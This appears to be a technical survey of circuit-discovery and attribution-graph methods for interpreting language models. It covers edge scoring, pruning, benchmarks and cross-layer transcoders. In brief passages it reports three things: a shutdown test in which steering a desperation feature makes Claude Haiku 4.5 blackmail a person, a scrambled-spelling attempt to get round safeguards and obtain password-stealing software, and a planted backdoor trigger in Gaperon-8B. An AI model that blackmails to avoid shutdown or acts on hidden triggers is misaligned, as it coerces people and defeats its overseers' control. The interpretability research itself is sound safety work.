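The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. Nanda estimated the speedup for GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching each of its 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, whereas the gradient method takes about as much compute as four, so it is about 30,000 times faster. EAP can also be used on much larger models than ACDC can, and researchers have applied it to Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters.

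The estimate is reasonable for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, and poor for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream. Nanda recommended using it to find candidate components and then checking those with real patches. Missing an important component in the first step is worse than including an unimportant one, because researchers can rule out unimportant candidates later but only check the components the estimate picked out.

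In the toy network, the estimate is too high for both of the edges into $f_1$. These edges carry 2 (from $f_0$) and 1 (from the input) on the reference prompt, and both carry 0 on the counterfactual. The slope of $f_1(A) = A^2$ at $A = 3$ is 6, so the estimated drops are 6 × 2 = 12 and 6 × 1 = 6. The true drops are 8 and 5. The estimate of 12 is impossible because $f_1$ contributes only 9 in total.

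Nanda's original version instead takes the slope on the counterfactual prompt, to estimate how much of the behaviour a patch would restore. In the toy, $A$ and the slope are both 0 on that prompt, so both edges score zero, although restoring each one alone raises the output of $f_1$, by 4 and 1 respectively.

### Averaging the gradient

A slope at one point goes wrong when the curve bends on the way to the other. *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, averages the slope over a series of blends between the two prompts:

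$$\text{score} = \big(z_u(r) - z_u(c)\big) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}\bigg|_{c + \alpha(r - c)} d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over a few values of $\alpha$ replaces the integral, and each value requires another forward and backward pass. In the toy example, the slope rises evenly from 0 to 6, so its average is 3.

| Edge into $f_1$ | True drop when cut alone | Slope at the reference | Averaged slope |
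|---|---|---|---|
| From $f_0$ | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| From the input | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum of the two | 13 | 18 | 9 |

Cutting both edges lowers the output by 9. Only the averaged scores add up to 9, because averaging gives each edge half of the joint term of 4, while actually cutting either edge removes the whole term.

The first column is the relevant one for choosing a single edge to cut. The averaged score of 6 divides the credit fairly, but cutting that edge alone removes 8. All three columns rank the edges correctly here, but that is partly luck. Suppose $f_1$ instead returned its input unchanged up to 1 and returned 1 for anything larger. The average slope would then be 1/3, and the scores would be 2/3 and 1/3, but cutting either edge alone would change nothing because the other still supplies an input of at least 1. Since an edge can score high and still have no effect when removed, anyone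 planning a cut needs to run the model with that edge cut.

The other weakness appears when a behaviour is spread over many edges. Khadka looked for the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match with the full model's predictions and 0 is the score with every edge cut. With EAP-IG, the candidates were the 3,000 highest-scoring edges.

| Behaviour in GPT-2 small | ACDC, edges | ACDC, forward passes | EAP-IG, edges |
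|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" to match a name | 67 | 4,155 | 100 |
| Choosing a later year to end a war | 84 | 4,383 | 100 |
| Indirect objects | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 |
| Completing a code comment | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 |
| A simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 0.9 not reached |
| Naming a country's capital | 0.9 not reached | 5,171 | 0.9 not reached |

Choosing edges by precomputed EAP-IG scores, which estimate each edge's effect on the logit difference, takes almost no compute. For sharply localised behaviours, the resulting circuit is nearly as small as ACDC's. For other behaviours, the circuit is several times larger or the method fails. Khadka also tried scores for the KL divergence, but this mostly changed which behaviours the method failed on.

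### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the whole search as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed. Each edge gets an adjustable number between 0 and 1, its *mask*, which blends the edge's reference value with its counterfactual value. The input to component $i$ becomes

$$\sum_{j} \big( m_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - m_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big)$$

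where $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component $j$ on the reference prompt, $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the counterfactual, and $m_{ji}$ is the mask. Training lowers the KL divergence from the full model while a penalty pushes masks towards zero. At the end, the algorithm rounds every mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit. Because all the masks change together, the search can take account of how edges interact. The same machinery can also train a mask to break a behaviour.

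This method uses more memory. Each component needs its own weighted sum of all earlier outputs, so the model has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on indirect-object prompts from 30 templates, at a setting where each removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
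|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 51 minutes |

Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so at this size the other two circuits did worse than random guessing. Edge Pruning barely slows down with more data because it takes a fixed number of training steps. The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning, because it directly optimises the quantity that the table reports and the EAP here is the plain version without averaging. On an easier set of prompts with only one template, the gap was small.

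In CodeLlama-13B, the method found circuits for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". Each run used 32 H100 graphics processors for about 35 hours. The circuit for prompts with instructions had 1,041 edges and scored 79.25%, against 82% for the full model. The circuit for prompts with worked examples had 1,464 edges and scored 87.25%, against 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model solves the task in much the same way for both kinds of prompt. But even a circuit with 0.03% of the edges was too large for the researchers to interpret in full.

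The circuits also aren't unique. The researchers repeated the GPT-2 search 12 times with different random starting values on each of three tasks. The circuits were about equally faithful and about the same size, but any two had only 42% to 72% of their combined edges in common. Some edges seem indispensable and others interchangeable, so a circuit from a single run is an incomplete list of what one would have to cut.

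### Searching over whole paths

All these methods score edges, and a high-scoring edge need not belong to any complete route from input to output. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score whole paths instead. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, follows a change along one path and ignores everything it would otherwise set off. For a path through components $a$ and $b$, it computes

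$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the components' normal inputs and $x'_a$ is the counterfactual input to $a$. It adds the last change to the final residual stream and reads off the new logits. Only the components on the path have to run again. In the toy, the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$ starts with a change of −2 and ends with $1^2 - 3^2 = -8$, and the path straight into $f_1$ ends with −5. These are the exact single effects, and each still includes the whole joint term.

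To avoid testing every path, the search starts at the logits and extends paths backwards, one component at a time. It drops a partial path once its effect falls below a threshold, assuming that a longer version won't have a larger effect. This assumption can fail when two routes through the same late component cancel each other out, because the component then looks unimportant and the search misses both routes.

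With a low threshold, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. It did very well on benchmark tests with GPT-2 small but badly with Qwen-2.5, which has half a billion parameters and twice as many layers. A lower threshold would find more paths, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls, and Brunello and colleagues consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

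Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, use paths to separate a general language skill from whatever else a prompt requires. They first split each MLP block's response to a sum into its responses to the separate parts, plus a correction they call compensation. In the toy, $f_1(2 + 1) = f_1(2) + f_1(1) + 4$, so the compensation is the joint term, 4. The paths run only through the other pieces, so none of them includes the joint term.

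ACDC then finds a circuit for each of three versions of every text: the original, one altered to remove the skill, and one that keeps only what the model would predict from the last token. A path counts towards the skill if it appears in the circuit for the original text but in neither of the others in a large enough share of the samples.

Chen and colleagues studied three skills in GPT-2 small, each expected to build on the one before: using the previous token, repeating an earlier pattern (induction), and following examples in the prompt. The main paths for the previous-token skill were mostly in layers 0 to 2, those for induction mostly in layers 0 to 6, and those for following examples in nearly all layers. The paths for induction and the previous-token skill overlapped by 74%, compared with 19% for circuits from ACDC alone. This fits the idea that complex skills reuse simpler ones.

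The evidence that the paths are specific to their skills is weaker. Removing a skill's 325 to 622 paths cut the share of unchanged predictions from 100% to 8% or less, whereas removing 500 random paths left 18% to 30%. But removing any one skill's paths destroyed all the other skills too. This could be because the skills share parts, or because the removed paths include some that the model needs for almost any prediction. The published test includes no unrelated task that could distinguish between these explanations. The method also requires a number of runs that grows with the square of the number of layers times components. For GPT-2 small, the only model Chen and colleagues tested, this is on the order of 100,000 runs.

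### Shrinking or reusing the search

Another way to save time is to discard unpromising components before running the slow tests. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, rank attention heads with two quick pruning scores, one of which measures how much a head's input differs between the reference and counterfactual prompts. They keep any head that ranks highly on either score, which removes 56% of heads on average, then run automatic path patching on the rest. The method, Accelerated Path Patching, reduced computation by 60% to 93% in models of up to seven billion parameters. Its circuits restored 70% of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76% for ordinary path patching. It cannot recover a head discarded in the first stage, and on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 large it found fewer than half of the heads that path patching had found. It also leaves out MLP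 blocks.

To avoid starting afresh for each behaviour, Khadka's MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train one policy that removes edges step by step, with a reward for small circuits that keep the behaviour. After training on 12 behaviours, the policy found fairly faithful circuits for seven new ones without further training. These circuits included most of the components that earlier researchers had identified by hand. A search takes about 2,500 forward passes, fewer than ACDC needs, but training the policy took about 600,000, and getting its best circuits takes about 40,000 more for each new behaviour. ACDC still found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours in the comparison.

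MechRL also depends on EAP-IG to reduce GPT-2 small's edges to 3,000 candidates before it starts. Khadka had to leave out ordinary induction because it took about 16,000 candidates to include a faithful circuit. Some behaviours may have no small circuit in a normally trained model, and some researchers change the training to produce one.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Different papers use different prompts, graphs and ablations, so their results are hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to provide a common test. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the graph. The benchmark replaces everything outside each circuit with counterfactual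 values and computes

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. Two scores summarise the results across sizes. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

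A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This is easy to achieve by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the right name. CPR therefore rewards finding components that help the right answer, whereas a circuit scores well on CMD by matching the full model, including the components that work against that answer.

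*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the standings from a competition that used the benchmark's private test set. The table lists CMD before CPR. It also includes two rows from the comparison in Brunello and colleagues' paper, one for exact patching of every edge and one for UGS, a learned-mask method from Li and Janson.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
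|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| UGS | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
| Stable edges (Nikankin and colleagues) | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
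| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

Circuits whose faithfulness averages 1.63 can't also be within 0.02 of 1, so many of these pairs must come from different selections of edges. The hybrid ensemble that Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) submitted in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* averages the scores of three EAP variants and Edge Pruning. Nikankin and colleagues discard edges whose estimated effect changes sign from one sample of prompts to another.

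On Qwen-2.5, exact patching had a worse CMD than the gradient methods that approximate it, although its CPR on indirect objects was far higher than EAP's. One possible reason for the poor CMD, seen in the toy network, is that single effects count joint terms twice, so choosing edges by their exact single effects may not produce the set that best matches the model. Scores also get worse on harder tasks. For Llama-3.1, EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.01 on indirect objects but 0.22 on the harder science questions.

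The choice of ablation can matter as much as the choice of search method. On GPT-2, Isolating Path Effects had a CMD of 0.28 when it deleted paths and 0.02 when it gave them counterfactual values. The benchmark also uses counterfactual values to test circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) asks whether the worse of two circuits of the same size can score better on such metrics.

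Newer methods have since beaten some of these results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that, compared with the benchmark's original methods, a modified gradient method called RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two. In the most recent comparison, from October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested their method JuntaLearner against the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which also learns a ranking. JuntaLearner patches whole sets of heads together and gradually learns which sets matter most, while holding some later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate. JuntaLearner had the better CMD on the public test set.

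Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object to the scores themselves. Both scores give the step from 1% to 2% of the graph the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, even though nearly any ranking has recovered the behaviour by then. Both also measure what a circuit can do alone, so neither shows whether the behaviour stops when the circuit is removed from the full model. The researchers therefore added a measure called *kill*, which is the performance lost when the circuit's heads receive counterfactual values, as a share of the performance lost when all heads receive them. A second measure, *net*, subtracts the average damage to other tasks. JuntaLearner beat *Matryoshka attribution* on both new measures.

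## Mapping what lies downstream of a feature

The searches described so far start from a behaviour and work back to the components behind it. Researchers can also start from a known feature and trace what it influences, either by removing it and seeing what changes in later layers or by calculating its connections from the model's weights. Anyone planning a cut needs to know what the feature influences, because it may contribute to both an unwanted behaviour and several useful ones.

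### Removing a feature and rerunning the later layers

Two papers from 2026 apply removal on a large scale to single-cell models. These are transformers whose tokens stand for genes, trained on measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Like language models, they have a residual stream, attention heads and MLP blocks, so the procedure should carry over to language models even if the numerical results don't.

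Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, traced 120 features with clear biological labels in Geneformer, an 18-layer model. The follow-up, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, dropped the requirement for a label and tested all 4,065 features that were active often enough at layer 5. The procedure was:

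1. Run the model once on each of 20 cells. Store the residual stream at layer 5 and the strengths of all sparse-autoencoder features at layers 6, 11 and 17.
2. Set one layer-5 feature to zero.
3. Rerun the model from layer 5 onwards and compute the later features' strengths again.
4. For each later feature, calculate Cohen's $d$, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation.
5. Record an edge if $|d|$ is above 0.5 and a score for the consistency of the effect is above 0.7.
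6. Restore the feature and move on to the next one.

This took 17.7 hours on a laptop. Without storing the unaltered runs, it would have taken about 20 days. Each feature still needed about 16 seconds, so the largest dictionary described below, with 30 million features, would take 15 years at that speed.

The search found 1,393,850 edges. The average feature had 343, or about 2.5% of the 13,824 features it could have affected, but 72 features had more than 1,000, and one had 2,138. About half of all the edges led to layer 6, the next layer, and 18% led to layer 17. Of the 20 most connected features, eight had no biological label, so a search restricted to labelled features would have missed them. Kendiukhov presents the total as 27 times the 52,116 edges of the first study, but that comparison is based on 30 source features for the earlier edges, while the first paper reports 120. The two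 studies also used different numbers of cells and later layers.

An edge of this kind represents a total effect, including any part that passes through the layers in between. In the first study, removing a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 weakened a related feature at layer 5 ($d = -3.84$) and a cell-division feature at layer 17 ($d = -2.30$). Removing the layer-5 feature also weakened the one at layer 17. Kendiukhov describes the effect from layer 0 to layer 17 as a connection that bypasses layer 5, but the experiment can't show this. Testing it would require holding the layer-5 feature at its original value while removing the layer-0 feature, as in path patching.

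The signs of the edges are also easy to misread. The first study calls 80% of its edges "inhibitory" because removing the source lowered the target, but in ordinary usage a source with that effect supports the target.

Two of the first study's checks are weaker than they look. Between 91% and 95% of the features that responded to a removal also appeared on an independent list of features that tend to be active together with earlier ones, but that list contained 89% to 95% of all the features in those layers. Features picked at random would therefore have matched it about as well, although Kendiukhov takes the overlap as validation of both methods. The other check compared the edges with laboratory experiments that switched genes off. The edges predicted the direction of the change 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This mainly tests whether the model has learned real biology,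 so even a map that described the model perfectly could fail the check.

### Learning the connections from activations alone

A cheaper approach is to run the model normally, record its features, and look for statistical relationships between them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do this with CircuitLasso, which predicts the features at one layer from those at an earlier one. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the earlier and later feature strengths over many inputs, it finds the table of weights $A$ that minimises

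$$\|Z_j - A^\top Z_i\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the nonzero weights become the edges. The method needs one forward pass per input and no backward passes.

Yin and colleagues compared it with gradient methods on 17 tasks in small transformers whose true circuits are known. It got 3.16 edges wrong on average, against 2.98 for EAP-IG, and took a third of the time. But that test used the models' ordinary components. There is no equivalent score for sparse-autoencoder features, because nobody knows their true graph in a normally trained model.

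The method produced some plausible chains and some doubtful ones when the researchers applied it to features in GPT-2 small. One edge ran from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". The researchers call this edge spurious and suspect that the two ideas appeared together in many of the example sentences. They also warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. The method is best suited to proposing edges that researchers can then test by removing the source feature.

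### Cross-layer transcoders

Researchers can also calculate the connections between features from the model's weights, but the MLP blocks make this harder. A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream before and after an MLP block, but not how the block changes it. Because the block is nonlinear, one feature's effect on the block's output depends on which other features are present.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by replacing the blocks. The researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads one direction of the residual stream at its own layer, and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^\ell$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

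$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} a^k$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training makes $\hat{y}^\ell$ match the real MLP output at every layer while keeping most features at zero.

The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoders had an average of 88 active features per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku. Training takes a lot of compute, and the team estimates that a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100 graphics processor.

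The transcoder imitates the MLP blocks only roughly. When the researchers replaced all the MLP blocks in the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure. Small errors in each layer also add up by the output.

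### Building an attribution graph

To get closer to the original model, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate transcoder version for each prompt. They run the original model and record every head's attention weights and the normalisation scaling factors. They then fix these values in the transcoder version and add back the difference between the original and imitated MLP outputs as a constant. The result matches the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

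With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^\top J_\ell \, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength on this prompt, $d_s^\ell$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry a signal from the source's position to the target's. It leaves out the MLP blocks, whose work the features now represent.

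The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so they show where that value came from. However, removing an edge can change the feature's output by a different amount than the edge contributed. Suppose two edges bring 0.9 and 0.5 to a feature with a threshold of 1. The feature is active at 1.4. Removing the smaller edge leaves 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off and loses 1.4, although the edge supplied only 0.5.

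The graph also needs *error nodes*, which hold the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the software takes absolute values and rescales the edges into each node to add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

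$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. One graph for completing an acronym shrank to 55 nodes at this setting and to 236 at 95%. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two large contributions that cancel each other still count as influential.

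### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", and their graph showed several parallel routes. One route works on the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature that responds to that combination, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 30 or sums near 92. Late in the model, the routes combine to give 95.

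To test this, the researchers inhibited groups of features and let the change carry through the later layers. Inhibiting the "ends in 6" group suppressed the rest of the last-digit route and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, inhibiting "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. It gave 91, and the researchers caution against reading much into the exact digits. Inhibiting the features for rough size disrupted the size estimate and left the last-digit route alone.

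The experiment supports the claim that there are separate routes, but it is an easy test for the graph to pass. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the team set them to the negative of their original values. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also kept attention fixed, which nearly guarantees that a feature directly connected to the inhibited one will respond as the graph predicts. Results further downstream, such as the final answer, are more informative.

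More systematic tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The team also made the same changes inside the original model and its transcoder version. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable across a few layers than across many. None of these tests allowed attention to change, as it could after a real cut.

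### Why a head looked where it did

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what a head moved but not why it attended to that position, and for some prompts the why is the interesting part. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph accounts for this with an edge from the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show how the model picked that word out of the sentence.

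Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the residual streams at the two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

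Here $x_q$ is the stream at the position the head writes to, and $x_k$ is the stream at a position it might read from. Feature $v_i$ has strength $a_i$ in $x_q$, feature $v_j$ has strength $b_j$ in $x_k$, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features contribute most to the head's attention score.

The researchers also had to find out which heads carried each edge. Two features that are many layers apart can be connected through an enormous number of chains of heads. The team therefore gave up the cross-layer transcoder for this purpose and put a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge never crosses more than one layer of heads. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from $s$ to $t$ is then

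$$a_s a_t \big(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\big) \times \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and the last factor is its attention weight between the two positions. The drawback is that the edges through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, so they may hold only very close to the original prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the heads that copied the name responded to names in general and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only when calculating where those heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other names for aunts. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

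In another case, the model says yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The team had guessed that the model would first work out a banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

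The method explains a head's scores, but each attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions, because the softmax normalizes across all of them. A head may attend to one word largely because something lowered the scores of the others. The terms for those positions are available, but researchers still have to look through them by hand.

### Two features for "green"

Attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time. To describe a feature more generally, researchers can calculate its connection to every later feature without using any particular prompt. This *virtual weight* is the overlap between what the source writes and what the target reads. The trouble is that millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair overlaps a little, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter out many of these accidental connections with a score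 they call TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution):

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

where $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight and the averages run over a large body of text. If two features are never active together, the score is zero. This has an awkward consequence for inhibition. A feature that always shuts another one off is never active at the same time as its target, so that connection also scores zero. The score also leaves out everything that attention heads carry.

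Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) tested whether such downstream connections help predict what a feature does. In the example, a prompt about the colour of grass activated two middle-layer features on the same token. Both features responded to similar texts about green and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

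The two features had quite different downstream connections. The feature that mattered fed features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other fed features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours in web pages. The researchers therefore expected the second feature to matter when the prompt asked for the hex value of green. When they inhibited it on such a prompt, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

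They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates from most to least likely to have this effect. A normalised rank of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Normalised rank |
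|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual way of labelling features, by the texts that activate them, was barely better than chance here. Downstream features helped only slightly. In a group of four, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 would move the right feature from an average position of 2.4 to 2.1. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

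The same team applied the idea to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses to do so. The features downstream of one desperation feature suggested acting on desperation, while those downstream of the others were about discussing it. Strengthening the one linked to acting made the model blackmail the person, but strengthening the others did not. The result doesn't show whether cutting that feature would prevent blackmail that arises in some other way.

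### What the graphs leave out

A graph for one prompt may not apply to another, even when the output is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The model seems to use different features for "during" in different contexts, or the transcoder splits one general feature into many narrow ones. Larger transcoders had narrower features. In either case, cutting the features found in a single graph could stop the model from writing "during" in one sentence but not in others.

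Reconstruction errors are worst on unusual text, which is a problem for safety work because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use such text. In one example, a user asked in scrambled spelling for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also show only active features, although a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model makes up an answer, one has to explain why these "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them by default. The team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

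A more basic criticism is that cross-layer transcoders can skip steps. One example is a small network that has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either +1 or −1, and must output 1 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first MLP block computes two intermediate results: $u$ is 1 if the first pair differs, and $v$ is 1 if the second pair differs. The second block computes the output, $\max(0, u + v - 1)$.

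Only four of the 16 possible inputs should give a 1. A cross-layer transcoder can therefore have one early feature for each of those four inputs, each writing the answer straight into the second block's output. The transcoder then reproduces every answer without using any features in the second layer. Its graph goes directly from input to output and doesn't show that the answer depends on $u$ and $v$. Someone who relied on the graph would expect an output of 1 to stay at 1 if $u$ and $v$ were both set to 0. In the real network, the output would become $\max(0, 0 + 0 - 1) = 0$.

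The training objective favors such shortcuts because the penalty on a feature grows with the length of all its output directions joined into a single vector. Writing equally strongly to nine layers makes that vector only three times as long as writing to one, whereas nine separate features would each incur the full penalty.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of their own model completing "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merges them into features at layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the merged graph omits. They accept that if the model really works this way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

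It is debatable how much a transcoder's shortcuts matter. One view is that a shortcut is harmless unless it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, so researchers should test transcoders on inputs unlike their training data. Another is that even perfect predictions would not show that a transcoder follows the model's own steps, because two programs can multiply numbers by different methods and agree on every input. The second view seems safer for cutting pathways, since a cut acts on the intermediate steps themselves. Separate transcoders for each layer are a useful cross-check, although their features may not match the model's real steps either.

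### A signal that no component adds to

Some information passes through many layers without any visible processing, and a map built from components' contributions can miss it. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in Gaperon-8B, a French-English model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. During training, its developers planted a trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that makes the model switch from English to French.

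They used causal tracing rather than attribution graphs, replacing the trigger's embeddings with noise and measuring how much of the preference for French returned. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gathered information from the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. Many heads contributed, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The MLP block in layer 31 accounted for about 62%, turning the signal into higher logits for French words.

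Between these two stages, from layer 8 to layer 30, the signal persisted in the residual stream, and Kulumba and colleagues report that no component added to it. Restoring any single MLP block in that range did not bring French back. They also found that restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% on average, which complicates the claim. But the result varied widely between prompts, and follow-up tests did not establish a clear role for that layer.

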